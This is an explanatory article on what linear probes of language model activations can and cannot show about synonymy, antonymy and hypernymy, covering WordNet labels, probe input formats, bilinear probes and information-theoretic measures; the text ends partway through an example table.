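# Linear probes for synonymy, antonymy and hypernymy in language models: what their accuracy shows

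## Word relations, hidden activations and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes between taking in a text and producing its output. The probe uses only those numbers to predict some property of the text. Here the property is a relation between two words, which may have the same meaning, have opposite meanings, or be a general term and one of its kinds. If the probe correctly labels word pairs that were not in its training data, the activations contain information that correlates with the relation. It is much less clear what that information is, or whether the model uses it.

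### Four relations between words

Two words are synonyms if they share a meaning, as *happy* and *joyful* do. Under a strict definition, usually credited to Leibniz, swapping one word for the other must never change the truth of any sentence. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues point out in *Introduction to WordNet* (1993) that hardly any words meet this standard, so they use a weaker definition that depends on context. *Plank* and *board* are synonyms in carpentry, for example, because *plank* can replace *board* in most sentences about it. They also treat similarity of meaning as a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label does not show.

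Some antonyms, or opposites, leave no middle ground, such as "alive" and "dead", while others do, such as "rich" and "poor". Most antonyms are close in meaning in nearly every respect, which makes them difficult for any method that measures similarity. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a giant and a dwarf, which are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but differ conspicuously in height.

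A hypernym is the more general word of a kind-of pair, and a hyponym is the more specific one. *Tree* is a hypernym of *maple*, and *maple* is a hyponym of *tree*, because English speakers accept the sentence "a maple is a kind of tree".

Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric. If *sad* is the opposite of *happy*, then *happy* is the opposite of *sad*. Hypernymy and hyponymy have a direction, and reversing the pair turns one into the other. Hypernymy and hyponymy are also transitive. A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so a maple is a kind of plant. Antonymy is not transitive, since the opposite of the opposite of *hot* is *hot*. Synonymy between spelled words is not transitive either, since *board* is a synonym of both *plank* and *committee*, but those two are not synonyms of each other. The example pairs in the table come from *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*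 (Diera and Scherp, 2026), a probing study of three language models.

| Relation of the second word to the first | Example | If the order is reversed | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | happy, joyful | still a synonym | no |
| Antonym | happy, sad | still an antonym | no |
| Hypernym | dog, animal | becomes a hyponym | yes |
| Hyponym | dog, beagle | becomes a hypernym | yes |

Hypernymy has a direction, but the usual measures of similarity are symmetric. By these measures, *dog* is exactly as similar to *animal* as *animal* is to *dog*, so telling a hypernym from its hyponym requires something other than similarity.

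### WordNet and its labels

In most of this research, the correct answers come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. The word *board* belongs to {board, plank} and {board, committee}, which mark two senses of the word. In WordNet's glossary, a lemma is the lower-case form under which the index lists a word. This is usually the base form, so someone who looks up *leaves* gets the noun *leaf* and the verb *leave*. Labelled pointers connect the entries. Miller (1995) reports in *WordNet* that the database by then held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses.

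Researchers build a dataset by following pointers of one kind and writing down the words at either end, without recording which senses the pointers connect. Miller lists three noun senses of *leaf*: the plant organ, the sheet of paper and the hinged flap of a table. *Sheet* is a hypernym of *leaf* only in the paper sense. A model's activations for the word *leaf* may fit the plant sense much better, in which case an apparent probe error is really a fault of the dataset. Miller estimated that about 17% of words have several senses, but Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, remark that most words in actual use have more than one. They avoid the problem by taking their nouns from SemCor, a collection of 352 articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb.

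Antonymy poses a different problem because it links particular word forms as well as meanings. English speakers readily call *heavy* and *light* antonyms but, as Miller and colleagues observe, they hesitate over *heavy* and *weightless*, although the two concepts are clearly opposed. WordNet therefore distinguishes direct antonyms, such as *wet* and *dry*, from indirect ones. For example, *moist* is an indirect antonym of *dry* because it is similar to *wet*. A dataset built only from direct links has no antonym label for *moist* and *dry*.

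WordNet's antonymy links do not always match people's judgments. Mohammad and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,506 pairs that WordNet links as antonyms. The most frequent answer was "yes, these are opposites" for 91% of the adjective pairs but only 66% of the noun pairs. A probe that reproduced every WordNet label would therefore still disagree with many speakers. Antonymy also depends partly on which words customarily go together, so knowing the relation is harder to distinguish from remembering the pairs than it is for hypernymy.

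### Why antonyms look like synonyms

Language models learn about words from the contexts they appear in. Context is a poor guide to antonyms, because almost any sentence that can contain *hot* can also contain *cold*. Soup and weather, for example, can be either. GloVe is a system that gives each word one vector based on the words that occur around it. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that GloVe's nearest neighbours of *small* include *tiny* and *little* but also *large* and *big*.

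Mohammad and colleagues measured how similar the contexts of paired words are, using 1,358 pairs each of opposites, synonyms and random words. On a standard scale, opposites averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036, so opposites had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms. The spread within each group was about as large as its average, so no threshold on this scale could sort the pairs into their groups. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, later computed the cosine similarity of each pair's word vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and similarly found that the values for antonyms and synonyms look much alike across several embedding models.

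Antonyms occur in similar sentences, but they also tend to occur in the *same* sentence ("hot and cold water", "neither rich nor poor"), which gives another clue to the relation. In *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) counted these co-occurrences in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs shared sentences significantly more often than chance, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. The antonyms were also closer together, an average of 14 words apart, compared with 17 for synonyms. The pairing is between specific words, so the antonym of *hot* is *cold* and not *chill*.

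This clue is not decisive either. In the data of Mohammad and colleagues, a word was on average more strongly associated with 3,559 other words than with its own opposite. But a language model can still pick up the clue, and Cao and colleagues warn that models may use it as a shortcut on tests of antonymy. Similarly, a probe that separates antonyms from synonyms may be detecting that two words often occur together rather than that they are opposites.

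### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Only 4,783 of the 9,405 words in Luisto's data are single tokens for BERT, a transformer from 2018. To get one vector for each of the others, a researcher has to combine the vectors of its pieces, for instance by averaging them.

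The model starts from a stored vector for each token, always the same one for the same token, and each layer then adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step in two parts (leaving out a rescaling operation):

h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small neural network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the results of every layer so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A token's hidden activation is its vector at a given layer. In the base version of BERT, it has 768 numbers.

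GloVe, word2vec and fastText have no such layers. They produce static embeddings, in which *bank* has a single vector whether the text is about rivers or savings. A transformer's starting vectors are static too, but after the first layer the activation for *bank* depends on the words around it. In many models, including the GPT and Llama families, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If word A comes before word B in a prompt, the activation at B can therefore carry information about A, but the activation at A can't depend on B.

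### Training a probe

Diera and Scherp's experiment illustrates the basic procedure. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five classes (synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms and unrelated words) and probed three models, which had 6, 12 and 32 layers.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay as they are throughout, so that training the probe cannot teach the model anything.
2. Run the model on each word pair and record a vector h at one layer. Researchers either combine the vectors of two words that the model processed apart or, as Diera and Scherp did, take h from a prompt that contains both. Their prompts were neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", and h was the average over all tokens of the prompt.
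3. Fit the classifier softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b adds one constant per class, so Wh + b is a list of five scores z₁ to z₅. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: class k gets exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all five classes. Training adjusts W and b until the correct classes receive high probability on the training pairs.
4. Test the probe on pairs that it has not seen, counting the class with the highest probability as its answer. Diera and Scherp kept back a fifth of the pairs and made sure that no lemma occurred on both sides of the division.
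5. Repeat the whole procedure at every layer, with a new probe each time.

Held-out pairs are essential because a large probe can memorize much of its training data. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models, has 4,096 numbers, so a five-class probe on it has more than 20,000 weights, but it trains on only about 4,000 different word pairs. Its accuracy on those training pairs is therefore almost uninformative.

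### Reading the score

A probe's accuracy means little without the accuracy of guessing for comparison. Guessing among five classes of equal size is right 0.20 of the time, so an accuracy of 0.50 is well above chance. With two classes of equal size, 0.50 is what guessing would achieve. Scores also vary somewhat by luck. On 1,000 test pairs in five classes, guessing would usually score between about 0.175 and 0.225, and the best of 32 layers will score somewhat higher than a typical layer through luck alone.

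Luisto reports chance-level accuracy for a classifier listed as "LR" (presumably logistic regression, like the probe above). Given raw embedding vectors from five models, it told antonyms from synonyms with accuracies between 0.47 and 0.52 when no word occurred in both training and test pairs. A shallow neural network reached 0.64 to 0.85 on the same split, so the raw vectors did contain usable information about the relation that the LR classifier failed to pick up. Barez and colleagues warn against treating low probe accuracy as proof that a property is missing.

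A probe's accuracy on one class should be read alongside its accuracy on the others, because a probe that always predicted "antonym" would get every antonym right and everything else wrong. Unequal class sizes also raise the overall accuracy a probe can reach by always predicting the same class. The dataset of Cao, Yamada and colleagues has seven classes, so guessing uniformly at random would score about 0.14. But hypernym pairs make up 28% of its 2.7 million items, so a probe that always predicted "hypernym" would score 0.28.

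For this reason they report F1 scores, which combine, for each relation, the fraction of the probe's predictions of that relation that are correct and the fraction of true cases it finds. They then train the same probe on random vectors and subtract its score from the original probe's score, to remove what the probe could achieve from the label proportions alone.

### Three claims about the model

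People may make three different claims based on a probe score well above chance. The weakest is that the relation is decodable, meaning that a classifier of the stated kind can predict it from the activations for word pairs outside its training set. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so that changing it inside the model would change the model's output in the expected way. The third is that the model represents the relation, meaning that something in its activations stands for antonymy itself, for example, rather than for a fact that often accompanies it, such as the two words often appearing in the same sentence. Barez and colleagues accept a high probe score as evidence that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

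## What a linear classifier can compute from two word vectors

The meaning of a probe's score depends on what the probe can compute. A linear probe takes one vector, but a word relation involves two, x for the first word and y for the second, so the researcher must combine them into one. With two of the most common methods of doing this, no linear probe can check whether the two words have the relation to each other, however much information the activations contain.

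### Ways to present a pair

In the table, u·x is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Each word's vector has d numbers, and the weight counts are for d = 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Input to the probe | Score for one relation | Weights, without b | Can the probe match the words? | If the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation: x followed by y | u·x + v·y + b | 8,192 | no | score can change |
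| Difference: y − x | w·(y − x) + b | 4,096 | no | score changes sign, apart from b |
| Elementwise product: x₁y₁, x₂y₂, … | w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + b | 4,096 | yes, one coordinate at a time | score stays the same |
| Every product xᵢyⱼ (bilinear probe) | xᵀWy | 16,777,216 | yes | score can change |
| Average h over a prompt with both words | w·h + b | 4,096 | only if the model has combined them | score can change after the first layer |

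A difference probe is a special case of a concatenation probe, because u·x + v·y becomes w·(y − x) when v = w and u = −w. Therefore, if a concatenation probe cannot compute a function, neither can a difference probe.

The earlier studies of language models that Cao and colleagues review used one of these two methods. Cao's team suspects this is part of why those studies found no general geometry of hypernymy. Some of the studies used probes with a hidden layer, which can multiply features together, so the limits below don't apply to them.

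### Four pairs that defeat concatenation

Robin–bird and hammer–tool are true hyponym–hypernym pairs. Swapping the second words gives two false pairs, robin–tool and hammer–bird. Suppose each word vector has only two numbers, one for birds and one for tools. Let robin be (1, 0), hammer (0, 1), bird (2, 0) and tool (0, 2).

| Pair | Hypernym? | Concatenation | Difference | Elementwise product | x·y |
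|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin, bird | yes | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| hammer, tool | yes | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| robin, tool | no | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| hammer, bird | no | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the concatenation column, the midpoint of the two true pairs and the midpoint of the two false pairs are both (½, ½, 1, 1). In the difference column, both midpoints are (½, ½). The midpoints would match for any choice of numbers, because the true pairs and the false pairs contain the same four words in the same slots.

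This matters because the class regions of a linear classifier are convex, meaning that if two points belong to a class, so does every point on the line between them. Fetaya, Lucas and Andrews prove this in *CSC 411 Lecture 07* by noting that the score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so a class with the highest score at both ends also has the highest score at the midpoint. If a probe labelled both true pairs "hypernym", their midpoint would be in the hypernym region. If it also labelled both false pairs "unrelated", the same point would be in the unrelated region. It can't be in both, so the probe gets at most three of the four pairs right.

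A linear probe can correctly classify three of the four pairs that have robin or hammer as the first word and bird or tool as the second. Suppose it gives robin 3 points, hammer 1, bird −2 and tool 1, and accepts any pair with a positive total. It correctly accepts robin–bird (1) and hammer–tool (2) and rejects hammer–bird (−1), but it wrongly accepts robin–tool, which has the highest total (4).

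Wider activations do not help, because in any number of dimensions the four inputs are the corners of a parallelogram, with the true pairs at opposite corners. The puzzle is a version of "exclusive or" (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Grosse, Krishnan and Zhang (2021), in *CSC 311*, use the same crossing-lines argument to prove that no linear classifier can compute XOR. They then add the product of the two inputs as a third feature, so that a linear classifier can solve the problem.

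The limit also applies to larger datasets. If a dataset contains n hyponyms paired with their n different hypernyms, along with all the mismatched pairs, a concatenation probe gives the true pairs and the mismatches exactly the same average score. This is because the probe adds one number for the first word to one number for the second, and each word occurs equally often among the mismatches. A probe could still accept a somewhat larger share of the true pairs than of the mismatches, but not systematically. The failure can be severe in practice. In *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg found that a concatenation classifier accepted 121 of 139 mismatches such as *rifle* and *animal*.

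The proof works for any relation, such as antonymy, with hot–cold and rich–poor as true pairs and hot–poor and rich–cold as false pairs. But it requires that the same words occur in true and false pairs. If the false pairs were robin–spoon and hammer–leaf instead, a concatenation probe could get all four pairs right without comparing the words in each pair, by learning that *bird* and *tool* are general words and that *spoon* and *leaf* are not.

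### The missing term

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, explain the same limit in another way. They consider support vector machines, classifiers that score a new pair by its similarity to certain pairs from the training data. A formula called a kernel defines the similarity. With a linear kernel, it is just the dot product of the two inputs. For a new pair (x, y) and a training pair (xₛ, yₛ), this gives

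concatenation: x·xₛ + y·yₛ

difference: x·xₛ + y·yₛ − x·yₛ − y·xₛ

Every term compares a word of the new pair with a word of the training pair, so the classifier has no x·y term, which would compare the new pair's words with each other. In the example above, x·y is 2 for both true pairs and 0 for both false ones, so it alone would have separated them. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) reaches the same result by splitting the probe's weights into a half for each word, and concludes that such a classifier makes its predictions from two independent terms.

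Levy and colleagues add that polynomial kernels, which raise the similarity to a power, also lack x·y and have the same flaw. They are right that the term is absent, but the flaw does not follow. Squaring the similarity for concatenation gives

(x·xₛ + y·yₛ)² = (x·xₛ)² + (y·yₛ)² + 2(x·xₛ)(y·yₛ)

The last term is large only when both new words resemble their counterparts in the *same* training pair. With robin–bird and hammer–tool as the training pairs, the squared similarities add up to 25 for each true pair and 17 for each false pair, so a threshold of 21 classifies all four pairs correctly. The team also trained classifiers with quadratic kernels. If those classifiers failed to match words, the cause must be something else, such as too little training data.

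Their remedy was a kernel that includes x·y directly. With it, the classifier accepted fewer mismatches, but overall performance improved only slightly. Even when a classifier can use the interaction between two word vectors, the vectors may not contain the information needed to identify the relation.

### Differences and word order

Difference vectors have a further problem with symmetric relations. Let δ be the vector for *cold* minus the vector for *hot*. Reversing the pair turns δ into −δ, but the bias b stays as it is. A probe that accepts the pair as antonyms in both orders must satisfy

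w·δ + b > 0 and −w·δ + b > 0

Adding the two inequalities gives 2b > 0, so b is positive. Suppose the probe also rejects an unrelated pair in both orders. Both scores for that pair must then be zero or less, so their sum, 2b, is also zero or less, and b cannot be positive. A linear probe on differences therefore cannot accept both orders of one pair and reject both orders of another.

A linear classifier on the difference vector δ can assign only the class with the largest bias to both orders of a pair, however many classes it has. This is because a class that scores highest at both δ and −δ also scores highest at their midpoint, zero, where each class's score is just its bias. But synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words all need the same label in both orders. The problem doesn't show up in a dataset that lists each pair in only one order. Concatenating the two vectors avoids it, because the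 sum of a class's scores for the two orders then depends on the words.

The change of sign is useful for directed relations. If b is zero, a probe that labels dog–animal as "hypernym" must label animal–dog as the reverse. In effect, the probe gives each word a number, w·x, and labels the word with the higher number as the more general one. If *robin* gets 1, *bird* 2 and *animal* 3, the probe accepts robin–bird and bird–animal, and therefore robin–animal, as transitivity requires.

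The distributional inclusion hypothesis, which Roller and Erk relate to difference classifiers, gives some reason to expect word vectors to contain a scale of generality. It holds that a hypernym occurs in all the contexts of its hyponyms and in others. If each number in a vector measured how often a word occurs in one context, the entries of y − x would be mostly positive for a hyponym x and its hypernym y. However, such a scale can only show which of two related words is the hypernym. If *tool* and *bird* have the same value on it, the probe accepts robin–tool as readily as robin–bird.

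### Probes that multiply

The elementwise product is the simplest way to let a linear probe compare two words. If all the probe's weights are 1 and the vectors have length 1, the score is the cosine similarity of the words, plus the bias. Other weights can pick out opposites. For example, *giant* and *dwarf* are alike except in size. If one coordinate is 1 for living beings and another is 1 for large things and −1 for small ones, the product is (1, −1) for *giant* and *dwarf* but (1, 1) for *giant* and *colossus*. A negative weight on the size coordinate then separates the antonyms from the synonyms. This relies on size having its own coordinate, but a model may well spread it over many. The product is also the same whichever word comes first, so it can't distinguish dog–animal from animal–dog.

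Combining features can overcome this. Roller and Erk describe an older classifier, Asym, that takes both the differences between the vectors' components and the squares of those differences as input. Since (yᵢ − xᵢ)² = xᵢ² + yᵢ² − 2xᵢyᵢ, the squares include the products xᵢyᵢ, while the unsquared differences preserve the direction.

A bilinear probe goes further and gives a separate weight to every product of a number in x and a number in y:

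xᵀWy = the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ over all i and j

Cao and colleagues explain this geometrically by rewriting the score as (Wᵀx)·y. For a fixed first word x, this is a linear classifier on the second word y whose weights, Wᵀx, depend on x. It can therefore give *bird* a high score when the first word is *robin* and *tool* a high score when the first word is *hammer*. A concatenation probe uses the same weights v for the second word whatever the first word is.

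The matrix W can also reflect whether a relation is symmetric or has an inverse. Swapping the words has the same effect as transposing W (exchanging its rows and columns). The matrix for a symmetric relation such as antonymy should therefore equal its own transpose, and the matrix for hyponymy should be the transpose of the one for hypernymy. Researchers use similar criteria to compare scoring formulas for knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts linking pairs of things. *RotatE* (2019), for example, represents each relation as a set of rotations. A relation is symmetric if every angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and reversing the rotations gives its inverse.

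In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this structure inside language models. They trained small transformers on facts about 1,000 made-up families, with eight relations such as *husband* and *son*. For half of the families, they left out all the facts about who was whose father or mother, though the remaining facts implied them. Only some of the models inferred the missing facts.

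The team then tried three kinds of probe on the models' activations for the names. The first adds a fixed vector to one person's activation to reach the other's, the second applies a linear map, and the third is bilinear. They tested the probes on families that were not in the probes' training data. In a model that had inferred the missing facts, the bilinear probe was over 95% accurate at its best layer. The other two stayed near or below one third, the accuracy expected from guessing among three plausible relatives. The transposed matrix for *husband* also worked as a probe for *wife*.

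The bilinear probe also scored low in a model that had not inferred the missing facts, so its many weights alone do not explain its success in the first model. Although invented family names are very different from English nouns, the experiment shows that activations can contain a relation that a probe can detect using products of the two vectors' entries but not using a fixed shift.

### The cost of a bilinear probe

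On Llama 3.1 8B, a bilinear probe has 4,096² weights per relation, or about 16.8 million, which makes about 117 million for the seven classes of Cao and colleagues. Their data contain 95,066 antonym pairs when each occurrence of a word in a text is counted separately, but these come from only 125 different pairs of dictionary words. A probe of this size could easily memorize them, so a high score would mean little without the strict separation of words between training and test data that they use. Their probes had only modest scores on unseen words. On their baseline, 300-dimensional fastText vectors, the same probe has only 90,000 weights per relation, so differences in raw scores between the two models may partly reflect probe size.

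Researchers can use fewer weights by restricting W to a product of two narrow matrices. With 20 columns in each, each relation takes 163,840 weights instead of 16.8 million.

A bilinear probe can match words, but it does not have to. Suppose all the word vectors share a common part m, so that x = m + x′. Then xᵀWy equals mᵀWy + x′ᵀWy, and mᵀWy depends only on the second word. The probe can use that term to learn which words tend to be hypernyms, just as a concatenation probe does.

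### Why a probe can fit any training labels

A linear probe that takes d numbers as input can fit any two-way labeling of d + 1 points in general position, whether the labels come from WordNet or from coin flips. General position here means that no point lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Let tᵢ be the desired label of point hᵢ, either +1 or −1, and require that w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ for every point. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias), and general position guarantees a solution.

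With more points, some labellings become impossible. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives how many remain. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which a linear classifier with N adjustable numbers can divide p points into two classes. Here N is d + 1, to include the bias. Now add one more point. Every division that was possible before can be extended to the new point in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so

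C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Repeating this step leads to a formula with binomial coefficients:

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

For four points in the plane, N is 3, and the formula shows that a linear classifier can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a parallelogram, the two missing labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class, as in the robin and hammer puzzle.

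A linear probe on activations with 4,096 numbers can produce every labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The share it can produce falls abruptly, from almost all labellings of 7,500 points to almost none of 9,000.

Diera and Scherp trained their Llama probe on about 4,000 word pairs, with three prompts for each pair, which makes about 12,000 vectors. With one prompt per pair, the probe could have fitted any labels perfectly, but 12,000 vectors are too many for it to fit arbitrary labels. However, the three vectors from a pair always share a label and probably lie close together, so the probe may still have been able to fit nearly any labels.

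The counting argument is consistent with the four-pair proof. The four inputs in that proof form a parallelogram, so any three of them determine the fourth, and they are therefore never in general position when d is large. If each word occurs in only one training pair, no such parallelograms arise, and a concatenation probe on Llama's activations could typically fit more than 8,000 training pairs without error, even though it cannot match words.

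### Two words in one prompt

The impossibility proofs cover only the case where the model processed each word separately. In a prompt such as "Consider robin and bird together", attention can bring information about *robin* to the position of *bird*. How much it brings depends on a score of the form xᵀMy, where M comes from the model's weights. Kim and colleagues point out that bilinear operations like this are the basis of attention. The model may therefore match the words itself and add the result to the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it. High accuracy from a linear probe on such a prompt is better evidence about the model than the same accuracy from a bilinear probe on separate words, because the bilinear probe could have learned the matching during its own training.

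At the very start of the model, though, each token still has its stored vector, and nothing has yet combined the words. If both words are single tokens in a prompt of n tokens, the average vector before the first layer is

h = (c + x + y)/n

where c is the sum of the stored vectors for the rest of the prompt and is the same for every pair. A linear probe on h again computes one number for x plus one number for y, so it can get at most three of the four robin and hammer pairs right. Longer words change n, but the proof still holds. Multiplying the score by n does not change its sign, and turns it back into a sum with one part for each word.

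This average also ignores word order, since x + y equals y + x. This is true even of models such as GPT-2, which add a vector for each position at the start, because the average includes the same position vectors in either order. A small exception arises because many tokenizers give a word at the beginning of a text a different token from the same word after a space. In Diera and Scherp's prompt "A and B are connected", which word came first can therefore be recovered from the stored vectors.

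A probe on the embedding layer, the stored vectors before any layer has run, is therefore a useful baseline. It measures how well a linear probe can do by adding up separate evidence from each word. If it does nearly as well as probes on later layers, their scores are weak evidence that the model related the words to each other. A large improvement in later layers is stronger evidence, but the layers also add information to each word's own vector. After a few layers, for example, a probe may more easily detect from the activation for *robin* that robins are birds. To separate the two effects, a researcher can run the words in separate prompts, add their activations from the same layer, and train another probe on the sums. Diera and Scherp trained probes only on the layers' outputs, so they have no embedding-layer baseline.

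## What it takes to say that a model contains, uses or represents a relation

In the strict sense of information theory, the activations of almost any model contain relations such as synonymy, even if the model's weights are random. So before a probe's success can show that activations "contain" a relation, we need to define "contain" more narrowly.

### Why the words already contain the answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a label Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

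H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

For Diera and Scherp's five equally common classes, this is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The mutual information between the label and the activations R is the amount of uncertainty that knowing R removes:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

If a dataset gives each pair of words one label, the two words and their order determine that label, so they contain the full 2.32 bits of information about it. The model computes its activations from those words and a fixed prompt. No computation can increase the information its input contains about the label (the data-processing inequality), so the activations cannot contain more information about the relation than the words do.

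Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the original text does, provided that no two inputs produce identical activations. They consider this a mild assumption, because two long vectors of real numbers will almost never coincide. With enough computation, one could then recover the text from the activations and look up the label. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it would also apply to a system that gave every word pair its own random vector.

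The assumption fails in one case from the previous section. Before the first layer, the average of the stored vectors is the same for dog–animal and animal–dog. If both orders are equally common, this leaves one bit of uncertainty for the two fifths of pairs that are hypernyms or hyponyms, so the average contains only 1.92 of the 2.32 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is. The average loss of any probe on new data is at least H(Z | R), so H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. But if the words determine the label, the mutual information is known in advance, and we would learn nothing about the model even from a perfect probe.

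Real probes do not behave like perfect ones. The same team trained large probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either multilingual BERT's activations or fastText's static embeddings. BERT had the higher estimated information about part of speech in only five languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's activations identify the word and so determine its fastText vector. The shortfall came from training the probes on limited data. Such a probe measures how easily it can extract the label, and the team calls for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

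Information is easier to extract from trained models than from untrained ones. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained logistic regression probes to predict parts of speech from GPT-2's activations, with 90% accuracy. When they randomized the model's weights, accuracy fell to 39%. That is still far above the 13% from always guessing the most common tag, presumably because the random activations help to identify common words.

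### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the idea exact by limiting which predictors may use the activations. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, and let f[r](z) be the probability that predictor f gives to label z after seeing activations r. Then

H_V(Z | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](z) that any f in V can achieve

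I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest average loss without seeing the activations. The difference is the usable information. If V includes every possible function, it equals the mutual information. For smaller families it can be much lower. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but a reader without the key can use hardly any of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although it cannot create mutual information.

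In the robin and hammer puzzle, the label has one bit of entropy if the two true pairs and the two false pairs are equally common. The usable information for a linear probe on the concatenated vectors is exactly zero, because the true pairs and the false pairs have the same average score, so the probe loses at least as much on some pairs as it gains on the others. A linear probe on the elementwise products can separate the classes completely, so the usable information is the full bit. A transformer layer that does the multiplication therefore adds one bit of usable information for linear probes without adding any information about the words.

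A claim that a layer contains hypernymy is incomplete unless it names the family of probes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property. The family also affects how reliable the measurement is. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. The bound is tighter for larger samples and looser for more complex families, which is another reason for caution about bilinear probes.

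### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as the stored vectors of the words, by subtracting the baseline probe's performance from the layer probe's. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms, so the label has two bits of entropy. The baseline lets a probe tell only whether a relation is symmetric, which gives one bit. The layer has lost that information but has a feature that is "yes" for synonyms and hypernyms and "no" for antonyms and hyponyms, which also gives one bit. Subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0, even though a probe with both pieces of information could identify all four relations.

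Conditional probing gives the second probe both sources. If B is the baseline and R the layer's activations, Hewitt and colleagues compute

performance with [B; R] − performance with [B; 0]

where the semicolon means concatenation and 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the activations. With the negative average loss as the measure of performance, this estimates

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

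In the example, the result is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, ordinary subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the stored vectors fades, while the information that the model works out from context lasts much longer. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

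For word relations, the meaning of a positive result depends on the choice of baseline B. If B is the two words' stored vectors, the result still includes anything the layers add to each word separately. Activations from running each word in its own prompt are a stricter baseline, but a positive result may still only mean that the shared prompt helped the model identify the right sense of each word.

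### Description length

Two layers can also give equally accurate probes even when the relation is much easier to learn from one of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this ease of learning by the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of word pairs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p, so confident correct predictions shorten the message.

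Bob does not start with a trained probe, however. In the online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without one, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block, up to label t₂. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until t_S = n. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

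where pᵢ is the probability according to the probe trained on the first tᵢ pairs. In the following made-up example, the task is to tell 1,000 antonym and synonym pairs apart, so K = 2. Probes trained on all 1,000 pairs reach 95% accuracy on new pairs for both layers.

| Labels sent | Pairs used for training | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
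| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
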